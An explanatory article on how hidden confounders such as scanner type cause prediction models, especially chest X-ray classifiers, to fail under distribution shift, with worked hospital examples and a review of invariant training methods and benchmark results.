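# How confounders mislead predictions when the environment changes, and how explanations can diagnose the shift

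## What are confounders, environments and explanations?

A prediction model is a rule that a computer derives from past cases and applies to new ones. Suppose a hospital builds one to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Staff use portable scanners for patients too frail to leave their beds, and frail patients get pneumonia more often, so the model comes to rely on the traces a portable scanner leaves in the picture. Its predictions will look good in that hospital but go wrong in a clinic that uses portable scanners for everybody.

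The patient's frailty is a confounder here because it influences both the choice of scanner and the chance of pneumonia, which makes the two correlated. Many researchers hope that explanations, methods that show what a model relies on or how two datasets differ, can reveal such correlations before anyone acts on the predictions. Judging whether they can requires some vocabulary, much of which researchers use loosely.

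### How researchers test a model

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs match the known answers in a set of past cases, the training data, as closely as possible. A close match is weak evidence that the model will work on new cases, because it may have memorised the old ones. Developers therefore set some cases aside before training and score the finished model on those. These test data come from the same source as the training data, so a good score shows that the model works for other patients of the same kind. Developers need test data from other sources to find out whether it also works elsewhere.

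Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran both kinds of test on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of Indiana hospitals. They scored their neural networks by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

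Even the AUROC of 0.931 overstates how well the network detects pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Zech and colleagues tried a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and it scored 0.861. AUROC is the probability that a random pneumonia case ranks above a random pneumonia-free image. Roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the pneumonia-free images came from the NIH, so the hospital alone is usually enough to rank such a pair correctly. Tested on one hospital at a time, the same network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

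AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every patient's predicted risk leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a doctor who relies on the doubled risks will treat too many people. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested MedCLIP, a newer model trained on both X-rays and medical text. It reached AUROCs between 0.839 and 0.905 on three diagnostic tasks, but on all three its predicted probabilities did not match how often patients had the disease.

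Tests on data from elsewhere used to be rare. In *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019) cite a review that found such tests in 6% of 516 studies of medical-imaging algorithms.

### Environments and distribution shift

An environment is a setting that produces data in its own way, such as one hospital, one state or one period. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, put the idea in a formula. Write X for the inputs, Y for the outcome and E for the environment. A distribution shift is then any case in which

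P(X, Y | E = source) ≠ P(X, Y | E = target),

where the source supplied the training data and the target is where people use the model. In words, some combinations of input and outcome turn up more often in one place than in the other.

That can happen in several ways. In a *covariate shift*, the frequency of the inputs, P(X), changes, but each input still leads to the same outcomes. For example, if a café predicts cold drink sales from the temperature, a hot summer brings more hot days, but customers order the same things on a hot day as before. In a *label shift*, the frequency of each outcome, P(Y), changes, as when flu spreads in winter. In a *concept shift*, the outcome to expect for a given input, P(Y|X), changes. For example, leaving home at eight used to mean arriving on time, but since the bridge closed it means arriving late.

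The categories overlap more than their names suggest. Suppose 80% of people with flu cough, and 20% of people without it do. If 10% of the population has flu, 31% of people who cough have it. If flu rises to 30% of the population, that figure rises to 63%. The symptoms of flu haven't changed, but the change in its frequency has changed the right prediction for a coughing patient.

In medicine, such changes have ordinary causes. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) mentions record systems that code the same condition differently, and hospitals applying models built for inpatients to the wider community. A model can also cause a shift. If doctors act on its warnings and patients do better, the link between warning signs and bad outcomes weakens.

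A change in a confounder often appears as a concept shift. When a hospital starts using portable scanners for everyone, the pneumonia risk associated with a portable scan drops, although pneumonia still looks the same on the film.

### Confounders, spurious correlations and shortcuts

The 'influence' of frailty on the choice of scanner is a causal claim. *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls A a direct cause of B if forcing A to different values changes the likelihood of B, with everything else held constant. Imaging a healthy person with a portable scanner does not give her pneumonia, so the scanner is not a cause of the disease. Frailty is plausibly a direct cause of both the choice of scanner and the disease, which makes it a confounder.

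Confounders are often hidden, meaning that nobody has recorded them. A model can use a hidden confounder only through a proxy, which is a recorded variable that carries information about it. X-rays contain many proxies. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, point to the breathing tubes and ventilators visible in a public collection skewed towards intensive care patients, which indicate how ill the patient is. They also point to pacemakers in another collection, which indicate chronic heart disease.

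Statisticians long used a weaker definition, in which a confounder is roughly any prior variable associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, explain why this definition fails. Suppose that in a study of smoking and lung disease, wearing a seat belt is associated with not smoking, because both reflect respect for rules, and with healthy lungs, because both reflect care for one's health. Wearing a seat belt influences neither smoking nor lung health, but correcting for it distorts the result. Among people who wear belts, those with little respect for rules must mostly wear them out of care for their health, so the correction creates a new link between smoking and healthy living. VanderWeele and Shpitser propose instead that a confounder is a member of some smallest sufficient set, meaning a group of prior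 variables that removes the distortion when one corrects for all of them, but not when one corrects for only some.

Their definition is meant for measuring the effect of one thing on another, which a prediction model does not do. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* states the usual view that any variable which improves a prediction is useful, whatever its causal role, and *Prediction or causality* would keep the word "confounder" out of prediction studies entirely. That seems right within a single unchanging environment, but it is less convincing when the environment changes, because whether an association persists then depends on what produced it. The causal sense of the word is therefore worth keeping. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) complain that many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the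 misleading feature itself, which in the example would be the scanner's traces. They recommend calling such a feature a "shortcut" instead.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance when the shapes can appear anywhere, because it learned position and ignored shape. Both position and shape matched the labels in the training pictures, so the network could not have learned from them which one its designers intended.

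A shortcut need not involve a confounder. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so the drain is a consequence of the disease, but a model can still use it as a shortcut. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.940 when a drain was visible and 0.770 when none was. The patients without a drain are the ones who still need the diagnosis. The portable scanner is probably a mixed case, since pneumonia can itself confine a patient to bed.

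"Spurious correlation" is the loosest of the three terms. In statistics it means an association that is not causal, whether it comes from chance or from a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 (4%) used a causal notion. The most common meaning, found in 44% of the papers, was a correlation that failed to carry over to new data. Other papers used the term for correlations that were irrelevant to the task, that were harmful, or that a human would not have used. A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense without having any of these faults. Bell and Wang's example is moonlight and tides. Lighting up the beach would not raise the sea, but because the phase of the moon drives both, the brightness of the night predicts the tide fairly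 well from one year to the next.

So a confounded association is real in the data it comes from, and a model that uses it makes better predictions on that data. Some of these associations come from sensible practices. *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database* explains that British hospitals had reason to use portable scanners for infected patients during the pandemic, because staff could disinfect the scanners more easily and move them to the COVID-19 wards. But such a practice can stop, or differ at another hospital.

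Two experiments by Zech and colleagues show that a stronger link between hospital and disease can raise a model's score at the hospitals it was trained on while lowering it elsewhere. The training sets had the same size and overall pneumonia rate, and differed only in how the cases were split between Mount Sinai and the NIH. With 5% pneumonia at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana.

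Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, changed the test data instead. Their network detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78, and the scanner model could be identified from the same images with an AUROC of 1.00. When the researchers picked test patients so that those with and without fractures matched in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC for fractures fell to 0.67. When they also matched for scanner, department and other hospital routines, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. However, a fracture detector from another group kept an AUROC of 0.99 under the same kind of matching, although its data offered fewer variables to match on. Confounders in the data make it possible for a model to rely on them, but apparently not every model does.

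### Two meanings of "explanation"

An explanation can be an account of what a model relies on. Such an account is usually a feature attribution, which gives each input a score meant to measure how much it contributed to a prediction. For an image, researchers draw the scores as a heat map, or saliency map. Steinmann and colleagues describe the method as showing an expert what the model uses and leaving the expert to decide whether the model should use it. Researchers used this approach to examine models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays.

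An explanation can also describe how two datasets differ, which doesn't require a model of the disease. One common tool for this is a domain classifier, a model trained to predict which environment a data point came from.

People mix the two up, as they have with the most famous picture in this field, a heat map from Zech and colleagues that highlights a small metal token technicians place at the edge of the image. The heat map comes from a network that Zech and colleagues trained to name the hospital, but Bell and Wang present it as showing what the separate pneumonia model had learned, and Geirhos and colleagues tell the story in much the same way. The heat map explains how the NIH's images differ from the others, but it does not show whether the pneumonia network ever used the token. The hospital-naming network did not need the token either. When the researchers divided each NIH image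 into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough alone to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

A claim about portable scanners was also strengthened in retelling. Another of Zech and colleagues' networks sorted 6,254 portable X-rays into those from the wards and those from the emergency department without a mistake, partly because the two used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). From this, the researchers concluded only that a pneumonia model "could potentially" learn to favour portable scans, but Kelly and colleagues reported that the algorithm had learned the association. The experiment with altered pneumonia rates is much better evidence about the pneumonia networks themselves. It suggests that they used the hospital as a cue, but it doesn't identify which mark in the image revealed it.

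Looking inside the disease model does not always show which confounder it uses. Pedersen and colleagues attached small classifiers at 17 points along MedCLIP's image network to see where its confidence rises. Earlier work with artificial shortcuts had linked an early rise to noise spread over the whole image, which a scanner might leave, and a late rise to a local object such as a drain. They saw an early rise for collapsed lungs in a Spanish collection, which is consistent with a scanner effect. However, one of the two scanner makes had only four positive cases in the test, and its images also had a letter "R" in the corner, so they could not tell whether the model was using the scanner noise or the letter.

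All these methods explain a finished model. The alternative is to build a model that people can read from the start, such as a score that adds two points for fever and one for age over 65. Medical guidelines favour this kind of openness and recommend that researchers report every input and its weight. Zech and colleagues call that standard incompatible with deep learning. Their network had 6,963,081 adjustable numbers, and they describe heat maps as inexact. A readable model doesn't need a separate, inexact explanation, because people can see how it calculates the score. But they can't see why an input has a particular weight. A doctor might be suspicious of a point for "portable scan" but see no problem with a point for "admitted to ward 6" without knowing which patients the hospital puts there.

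## Why does a confounded model fail in a new environment?

A model learns how often an outcome occurs with a given input. If a confounder affects both, that frequency depends on how common the confounder is among people with that input. For instance, the pneumonia rate among patients who get portable scans depends on what share of them are frail. That share can differ between two hospitals, so a model trained at one can mispredict at the other even if frail patients run the same risk in both.

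One line of probability shows how the failure arises. Write U for the confounder, with X and Y for the input and the outcome as before. Then

P(Y | X) = Σᵤ P(Y | X, U = u) × P(U = u | X),

where the sum runs over the possible values of U. The first factor is the chance of the outcome among people with a given input and a given value of U. The second factor is the share of people with that input who have that value of U. A model that never receives U can learn only the weighted average on the left. If the shares change, the average changes too, even when the first factor stays exactly as it was.

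Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2024) start from the same formula in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*. Zuo and Wang (2026) point out in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* that a similar problem arises even when X really causes Y. For example, salt raises blood pressure, but so do some inherited conditions. If a clinic doesn't test for those conditions, the blood pressure it should expect at a given salt intake may depend on how many of its patients have them.

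Bayes' rule shows what can change the shares:

P(U | X) = P(X | U) × P(U) / P(X).

They can change because U becomes more or less common, or because X starts to depend on U differently. A mechanism is the rule by which a variable depends on its direct causes, such as P(X | U) here. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024) appeals to the principle that the mechanism producing an effect from its cause should stay the same across environments. This is plausible for the biology of a disease but much less so for the choice of a scanner, because a hospital can change its rules for choosing one.

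### A worked example

In an invented hospital, half of the X-ray patients are in intensive care (U = 1) and half are on ordinary wards (U = 0). The disease (Y = 1) affects 80% of the intensive care patients and 10% of the ward patients. Staff use a portable scanner (X = 1) for 90% of the intensive care patients and 10% of the ward patients. Within each group, the choice of scanner does not depend on the disease, so X and Y are independent given U. The model's training data include which scanner was used but not whether the patient was in intensive care.

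Out of 1,000 patients, 500 get a portable scan. Of these, 450 come from intensive care, and 360 of them have the disease. The other 50 come from the wards, and 5 of them have it. So 365 of the 500 patients with a portable scan are ill, or 73%. The formula gives the same answer: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Among the 500 patients without a portable scan, 85 are ill, or 17%.

A model trained on these data will learn the rule "portable scanner means disease". Of the patients it flags as diseased, 73% have the disease (its precision), and 78% of all its predictions are correct (its accuracy). The rule looks useful because calling every patient healthy would be correct only 55% of the time.

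In Change A, the model moves to a hospital where only 10% of patients are in intensive care. Disease rates within each group and the way staff choose scanners stay the same. Out of 1,000 patients, 90 in intensive care and 90 on the wards now get a portable scan. Of these 180 patients, 72 + 9 = 81 are ill, so precision falls to 45%. Accuracy rises to 81%, because most patients are now healthy and most of them get no alarm. Someone who tracked only accuracy would miss that the model now does worse than calling everyone healthy, which would be right 83% of the time.

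In Change B, the hospital keeps half of its patients in intensive care but starts using portable scanners for 90% of patients both there and elsewhere. The type of scanner no longer indicates a patient's ward, so it no longer helps predict disease. Of the 900 patients with a portable scan, 405 are ill, so precision is again 45%. This time accuracy falls to 46%, compared with 55% for calling everyone healthy.

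| | Training | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in intensive care, P(U=1) | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Patients with a portable scan, P(X=1) | 50% | 18% | 90% |
| Patients with the disease, P(Y=1) | 45% | 17% | 45% |
| Portable scans among the ill, P(X=1\|Y=1) | 81% | 48% | 90% |
| Portable scans among the healthy, P(X=1\|Y=0) | 25% | 12% | 90% |
| Disease among patients with a portable scan, P(Y=1\|X=1) | 73% | 45% | 45% |
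| Disease among the other patients, P(Y=1\|X=0) | 17% | 11% | 45% |
| Accuracy of the scanner rule | 78% | 81% | 46% |
| Accuracy of calling everyone healthy | 55% | 83% | 55% |

Something like change B happened during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Enhance Portable Radiograph for Fast and High Accurate COVID-19 Monitoring* reports that American guidelines made portable chest X-rays the preferred choice for COVID-19 patients. *Time series analysis of the demand for COVID-19 related chest imaging* counted 469 chest X-rays of patients with suspected or confirmed COVID-19. Staff took 442 (94%) with mobile machines, and 135 of those were of outpatients. A model that associated portable scans with grave illness would probably have overestimated the danger to many of these patients.

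The remaining term in the formula, P(Y | X, U), can also change, for instance when a new treatment protects intensive care patients from the disease. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of change on neural networks that tell dogs from cats. The training data had a faint watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, as if one photographer marked all their pictures and preferred to photograph dogs. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.92 on new pictures with the same pattern. The score fell to 0.79 when the watermark appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, as if the photographer had lost the preference, and to 0.86 when no picture had a watermark, as if the photographer had left. Networks trained with the watermark on half of each animal's pictures scored about 0.89 in all three tests, so the pictures themselves had not become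 harder to classify.

Scores fell further when the misleading signal covered the whole image. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on them scored 0.97 on pictures with the same pattern and 0.64 when brightness was unrelated to the subject.

Confounding alone does not make a model fail, as moonlight and tides illustrate. Clark and colleagues give a medical example in which a genetic disposition causes both the symptoms that lead to a diagnosis and an abnormality in a patient's scans. Both links are biological and may well hold in other populations. Whether the model fails depends on whether the mechanisms and the frequency of the confounder stay the same, which training data from a single environment cannot show.

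### Why the remedy depends on the cause

After either change, a doctor who follows up the model's alarms finds that most are now wrong, though about three in four used to be right. But a repair that works for one change can make the problem worse after the other.

After change A, the scanner is still informative. Patients with a portable scan are about four times as likely to be ill as the others (45% against 11%), and the model only needs new numbers. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, derive them. Write P for probabilities in the source and Q for probabilities in the target. Their formula is

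Q(Y | X) ∝ Σᵤ P(Y | X, U = u) × P(U = u | X) × Q(U = u) / P(U = u),

where "∝" means that one rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each group keeps its old disease risk, but its weight grows or shrinks with its size. Intensive care has shrunk from 50% to 10% of patients, so its weight is multiplied by 0.2. The wards have grown from 50% to 90%, so theirs is multiplied by 1.8. For a portable scan, the old weights were 0.9 and 0.1, and the new ones are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18. The two groups now count equally, and the corrected risk lies halfway between 80% and 10%, at 45%. Developers can achieve the same by importance weighting, which means training the model again while counting each intensive care patient as 0.2 of a patient and each ward patient as 1.8.

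The hospital can do this without new diagnoses as long as the old data show who was in intensive care. If staff still use portable scanners for 90% of intensive care patients and 10% of ward patients, an overall share of 18% portable scans means that 10% of patients are in intensive care. The problem is harder if the old data lack U. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues then require two more recorded variables in the source: a proxy for U, such as the region where a patient lives as a proxy for income, and an intermediate description, such as a doctor's summary, that carries the relation between X and Y within each group. Real proxies are often too coarse for this. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) deals with proxies that look the same for several values of U.

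Suppose the hospital applies this repair after change B. It observes that 90% of scans are portable, which fits the old habits only if every patient is in intensive care. The repaired model would therefore give everyone an 80% risk, when the true figure is 45%. The model should ignore the scanner after change B, but doing so after change A would give everyone the same 17% risk and lose the difference between the two kinds of patient. Ranking patients by scanner alone, with ties counted as half, gives an AUROC of 0.68 after change A and 0.50, no better than guessing, after change B.

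Zuo and Wang found the same split in a simulation with numerical data. The outcome depends on one recorded cause and one hidden cause, and the model can also use a noisy proxy for the hidden cause. Keeping the proxy is always better when the average of the hidden cause shifts, but eventually does harm as the proxy becomes noisier. By their formula, a model trained without any shifts should drop the proxy once the variance of its noise more than triples.

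In the hospital example, the share of portable scans shows which change occurred, because it falls after change A and rises after change B. But different changes can also produce the same share. Suppose it rises from 50% to 70%. If this is because intensive care now holds 75% of the patients, a patient with a portable scan has a 78% risk. If it is because staff have started to use the portable scanner for half of the ward patients, the risk is 55%. Zuo and Wang show that numerical inputs can be just as ambiguous. Extra variation in the hidden cause and extra noise in the proxy can produce exactly the same inputs but require opposite decisions, so no method that uses only the inputs can be right in both cases.

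Telling change A from change B requires outside information, for example from a call to the radiology department, or enough new diagnoses to retest the model. Methods that divide a loss of accuracy among its causes also depend on assumptions or data of this kind. The most thorough solution is to record the confounder, which here is whether a patient is in intensive care. A rule that predicts disease for everyone in intensive care would be right for 85% of patients in training, 89% after change A and 85% after change B, and its precision would be 80% in all three cases.

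### What stays constant when the confounder changes

Many corrections for distribution shift assume that one part of the data stays constant, but little stays constant under Change A. Only the number of intensive care patients changed, but the table shows that this altered the frequency of the inputs P(X), the frequency of the disease P(Y), the inputs typical of each outcome P(X | Y) and the risk for each input P(Y | X). Change A is therefore a covariate shift, a label shift and a concept shift at once.

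Where U acts determines which parts stay constant. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) compares three causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects.

In the graph U → Y → X, U directly affects only the outcome Y, and the outcome causes the input X. For example, the season (U) affects how many people have flu (Y), and flu causes coughing (X). The share of flu patients who cough does not change with the season, so P(X | Y) stays constant. A doctor who knows the new frequency of flu can work out the new probability that a coughing patient has flu.

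In the graph U → X → Y, U directly affects only the input X, which produces the outcome Y. The café's cold drink sales in a hot summer fit this graph, with the weather pattern as U. P(Y | X) stays constant when U changes, so the old predictions remain correct, although a simple model may need more training data from hot days if it had few.

In the scanner example, U affects both X and Y, so neither P(X | Y) nor P(Y | X) needs to stay constant when the environment changes. If only the frequency of each group U changes, the joint distribution of input and outcome within each group, P(X, Y | U), stays constant, but a developer who has no record of the groups can make little use of this.

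In the example, the hospital will make errors after change A if it assumes one of the simpler graphs. If it assumes a covariate shift, it will keep estimating a 73% risk of disease for patients with a portable scan, but the true risk is now 45%. If it assumes a label shift, it will expect portable scans for 81% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones, as in training. Even with no ill patients, 25% of scans would then be portable, but only 18% are. The label-shift model therefore fits the data best with a disease rate of zero, although 17% of the patients are ill. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues work out the error of both corrections in general and find that collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it.

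Change B breaks even the assumption that P(X, Y | U) stays constant, because staff choose scanners differently within each group. Methods built on this assumption, including the reweighting formula, therefore protect against a change in the mix of patients but not against a change in how patients are measured.

It is hard to tell how often hidden confounders shift in practice. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) differ between environments in eight real datasets, on subjects such as food stamps and hospital readmissions. They found differences in all four and took this to indicate shifts in hidden confounders. But two unrelated changes, such as a new scanner and a new strain of the disease, could also alter all four. The estimates for P(Y | X) also look unreliable. They are meant to measure how much learning the environment reduces uncertainty about the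 outcome when the inputs are already known. For a yes-or-no outcome, this reduction can be at most 1 bit, yet the estimates for seven of the eight datasets lie between 1.88 and 2.13.

### When the pooled trend has the wrong sign

In the scanner example, a confounder creates a link between two things that are unrelated within each group. A confounder can also reverse a link, as in Simpson's paradox, where two quantities rise together within every group but one falls as the other rises in the pooled data.

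Reddy and colleagues demonstrate this with a linear regression, which fits a straight line to the data. Their outcome depends on an input and a hidden confounder, and the environments differ in the average value of the confounder. Within each environment Y rises with X, but the line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. Their appendix gives equations for simulations of this kind:

X = 0.3U + noise,

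Y = X − 2U + noise.

For example, let U be the severity of an injury, X the hours of physiotherapy and Y the patient's recovery, each measured relative to some average. More severely injured patients get more physiotherapy. Each extra hour improves recovery by one point, but each extra point of severity reduces it by two.

The training data come from two environments, such as a clinic for mild injuries, where severity averages −2, and a clinic for severe ones, where it averages 2. Patients at the mild clinic get less physiotherapy (−0.6 on average) and recover well (3.4), while patients at the severe clinic get more (0.6) and recover badly (−3.4). A line fitted to all the patients passes near both groups, so it slopes downwards. If severity within each clinic and the noise in X both have a standard deviation of 1, the pooled slope is about −1.07, although the true effect of physiotherapy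 is +1.

Separating the clinics gives a slope of about +0.45 in each, which has the right sign but is too small. The environment is only a rough proxy for the confounder, so within each clinic the more severely injured patients still get more physiotherapy and recover less well. In the experiment by Reddy and colleagues, adding summaries of each environment's inputs, such as their mean and spread, also recovered the upward slope. Adding a recorded variable that depends on U improved the predictions further. Three training methods designed for changing environments got the sign wrong when given only X.

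A line whose slope has the wrong sign can still predict better than one with the true slope. The simulations in the appendix use test environments with average severities of 0 and 4. At an average severity of 4, patients get 1.2 units of physiotherapy and their average recovery is −6.8. The pooled line predicts about −1.3, which is a large error. But a line through the same centre with the true slope of +1 would predict +1.2, which is even further off, because it doesn't treat the extra physiotherapy as evidence of a more severe injury.

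The wrong sign causes harm when someone uses the line to decide how much physiotherapy to give. A manager who did this would cut physiotherapy to improve recovery, and every patient who lost an hour would recover one point less.

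## Does training on stable relationships solve the problem?

In the physiotherapy example, one relationship was the same at both clinics (an extra hour improved recovery by a point), while another depended on who attended which clinic. A natural remedy is to collect data from several environments and train the model to use only relationships that hold in all of them, which researchers call invariant relationships.

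Suppose some of the inputs have the same relationship to the outcome in every environment, so that P(Y | those inputs) does not change. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves that predicting from these inputs alone is optimal in an adversarial setting, roughly one where an opponent picks the new environment and can change everything except that relationship. The direct causes of the outcome are obvious candidates for such inputs, since the biology of a disease is more likely to stay the same than a hospital's routines.

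As Nastl and Hardt (2024) explain in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, the guarantee holds only if the model receives every direct cause of the outcome and the mechanism by which those causes produce the outcome stays the same. A hidden confounder breaks the first condition. The guarantee also covers only the worst case. If the new environment differs only mildly from the old ones, a model that also uses other inputs can have a much smaller error.

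### Four ways to train on several environments

Write Rₑ for a model's average error in environment e, also called its risk. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data and minimises the total error. If the environments are equally large, this means minimising

Σₑ Rₑ.

The resulting model can do badly in one environment as long as it makes up for this in the others. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) instead minimises the error in whichever training environment is worst:

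maxₑ Rₑ.

*Risk extrapolation* (VREX) keeps the total but adds a penalty for uneven performance:

Σₑ Rₑ + β × Var(R₁, …, Rₘ),

where Var is the variance of the errors across the m training environments. The developer chooses β. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, and a larger β gives up more average accuracy to make the errors equal.

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) splits the model into a part φ, which turns the inputs into a summary, and a part f, which predicts the outcome from that summary. Training minimises

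Σₑ Rₑ(f ∘ φ), on condition that f is the best possible use of φ in every environment.

The condition forces φ to discard any information whose relation to the outcome differs between environments.

Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 patients from each of two invented hospitals in the scanner example: the original, and the hospital after change B, where staff use portable scanners for 90% of patients. The only input is the type of scanner, and the error is the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy). Ordinary training predicts a 55% risk for patients with a portable scan and 22% for the others. IRM can't use the scanner type, because 73% of patients with a portable scan are ill at one hospital and 45% at the other. It therefore predicts a 45% risk for everyone, which is the disease rate at both hospitals. Group DRO makes the same predictions,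 and VREX approaches them as β grows.

| Average squared error | Ordinary training | 45% for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Original hospital (in training) | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Hospital after change B (in training) | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| New hospital like the one after change A, with fewer intensive care patients | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| New hospital that uses portable scanners for 10% of intensive care patients and 90% of ward patients | 0.37 | 0.25 |

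The stable rule is much better at the last hospital, where the staff's habits are the reverse of the original hospital's. But it is worse at the hospital with fewer intensive care patients, where a portable scan is still a warning sign.

If the developer had trained on the original hospital and the one after change A, no rule based on the scanner would have met IRM's condition. The risk for patients with a portable scan differs between the two hospitals. The overall disease rate also differs, so even predicting the same risk for everyone can't be the best rule at both.

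### Tests on real data

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 training methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The data are tables from sources such as hospitals and surveys, and the test environment differs from the training environments in, for example, region or type of insurance. No method consistently beat standard ones such as XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Methods designed for changing environments were no more accurate in the new environment than standard methods. They tended to lose less accuracy when the environment changed because they were less accurate to begin with.

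Nastl and Hardt tested the causal idea more directly, by choosing the inputs themselves. They used 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift, and sorted the inputs with the help of published research. In the diabetes task, for example, they classed education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They classed obesity as "arguably causal" because insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. On all 16 tasks, models given every input had the highest accuracy, within statistical error, in both old and new environments. On seven tasks, models limited to causal inputs did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

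These models had much less information. In two intensive care tasks, the causal set contained 5 of 7,491 inputs. But the larger "arguably causal" sets did not outperform the full set either, and almost none of the 500 random subsets that Nastl and Hardt drew for each task did. In these data, leaving out information apparently harms predictions more than unstable relationships do. IRM, VREX and three related methods also did not improve on ordinary models with the arguably causal inputs in any of the eight tasks with enough training environments.

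Reddy and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the source of the figures below, reports average accuracies for another comparison on TableShift data. The slides for the published version, *When Shifts Happen* (Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2026), repeat the accuracies for all three sets of inputs.

| Method | Inputs | Familiar environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | all | 85.2% | 77.0% |
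| XGBoost | arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| XGBoost | causal | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Neural network, ordinary training | all | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| Neural network, group DRO | all | 78.4% | 72.3% |
| Neural network, IRM | all | 71.2% | 64.9% |
| Neural network, VREX | all | 59.7% | 63.1% |

XGBoost's lead over group DRO mostly reflects the difference between trees and neural networks. Group DRO is only one point behind an ordinary neural network. The table also gives only weak evidence that clearly non-causal inputs help. XGBoost gained 6.8 points from the arguably causal inputs, many of which may be causes, and only 0.3 from the remaining inputs. The ordinary neural network lost about half a point when those remaining inputs were added.

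It is unclear which tasks the averages cover. The preprint gives eight tasks in one place and six in another. One of the six, on public health insurance, has only one training environment according to Gardner and colleagues, but IRM and VREX need at least two.

The averages also come from five random choices of settings, such as network size, which can disadvantage methods that need careful tuning. In an appendix, Reddy and colleagues tuned three of the methods on five tasks. In new environments, the ordinary neural network reached 80.9%, group DRO 79.6% and IRM 65.5%. Most of group DRO's gap with the ordinary network comes from one task, hospital readmission, where it scored four points lower.

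IRM's training seems to have failed. On the diabetes task, its accuracy over five runs averaged 43.5% with a standard deviation of 31.9 points, which is what would result if three runs predicted diabetes for everyone and two predicted it for no one. On the income and food stamp tasks, all five runs had the same accuracy to two decimal places, which also suggests that the model gave everyone the same answer. This is a good reason not to use IRM on such data, but it is poor evidence about whether stable relationships would help a model that learned them.

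### Are hidden confounders the reason?

Reddy and colleagues think hidden confounders explain why methods that search for stable relationships do no better than ordinary training, and why extra inputs help. When a hidden confounder shifts, these methods may find nothing useful, but other inputs can help as proxies for the confounder. For example, a state's economic policies may influence both household income and who receives food stamps, so an input that reflects those policies can improve the predictions.

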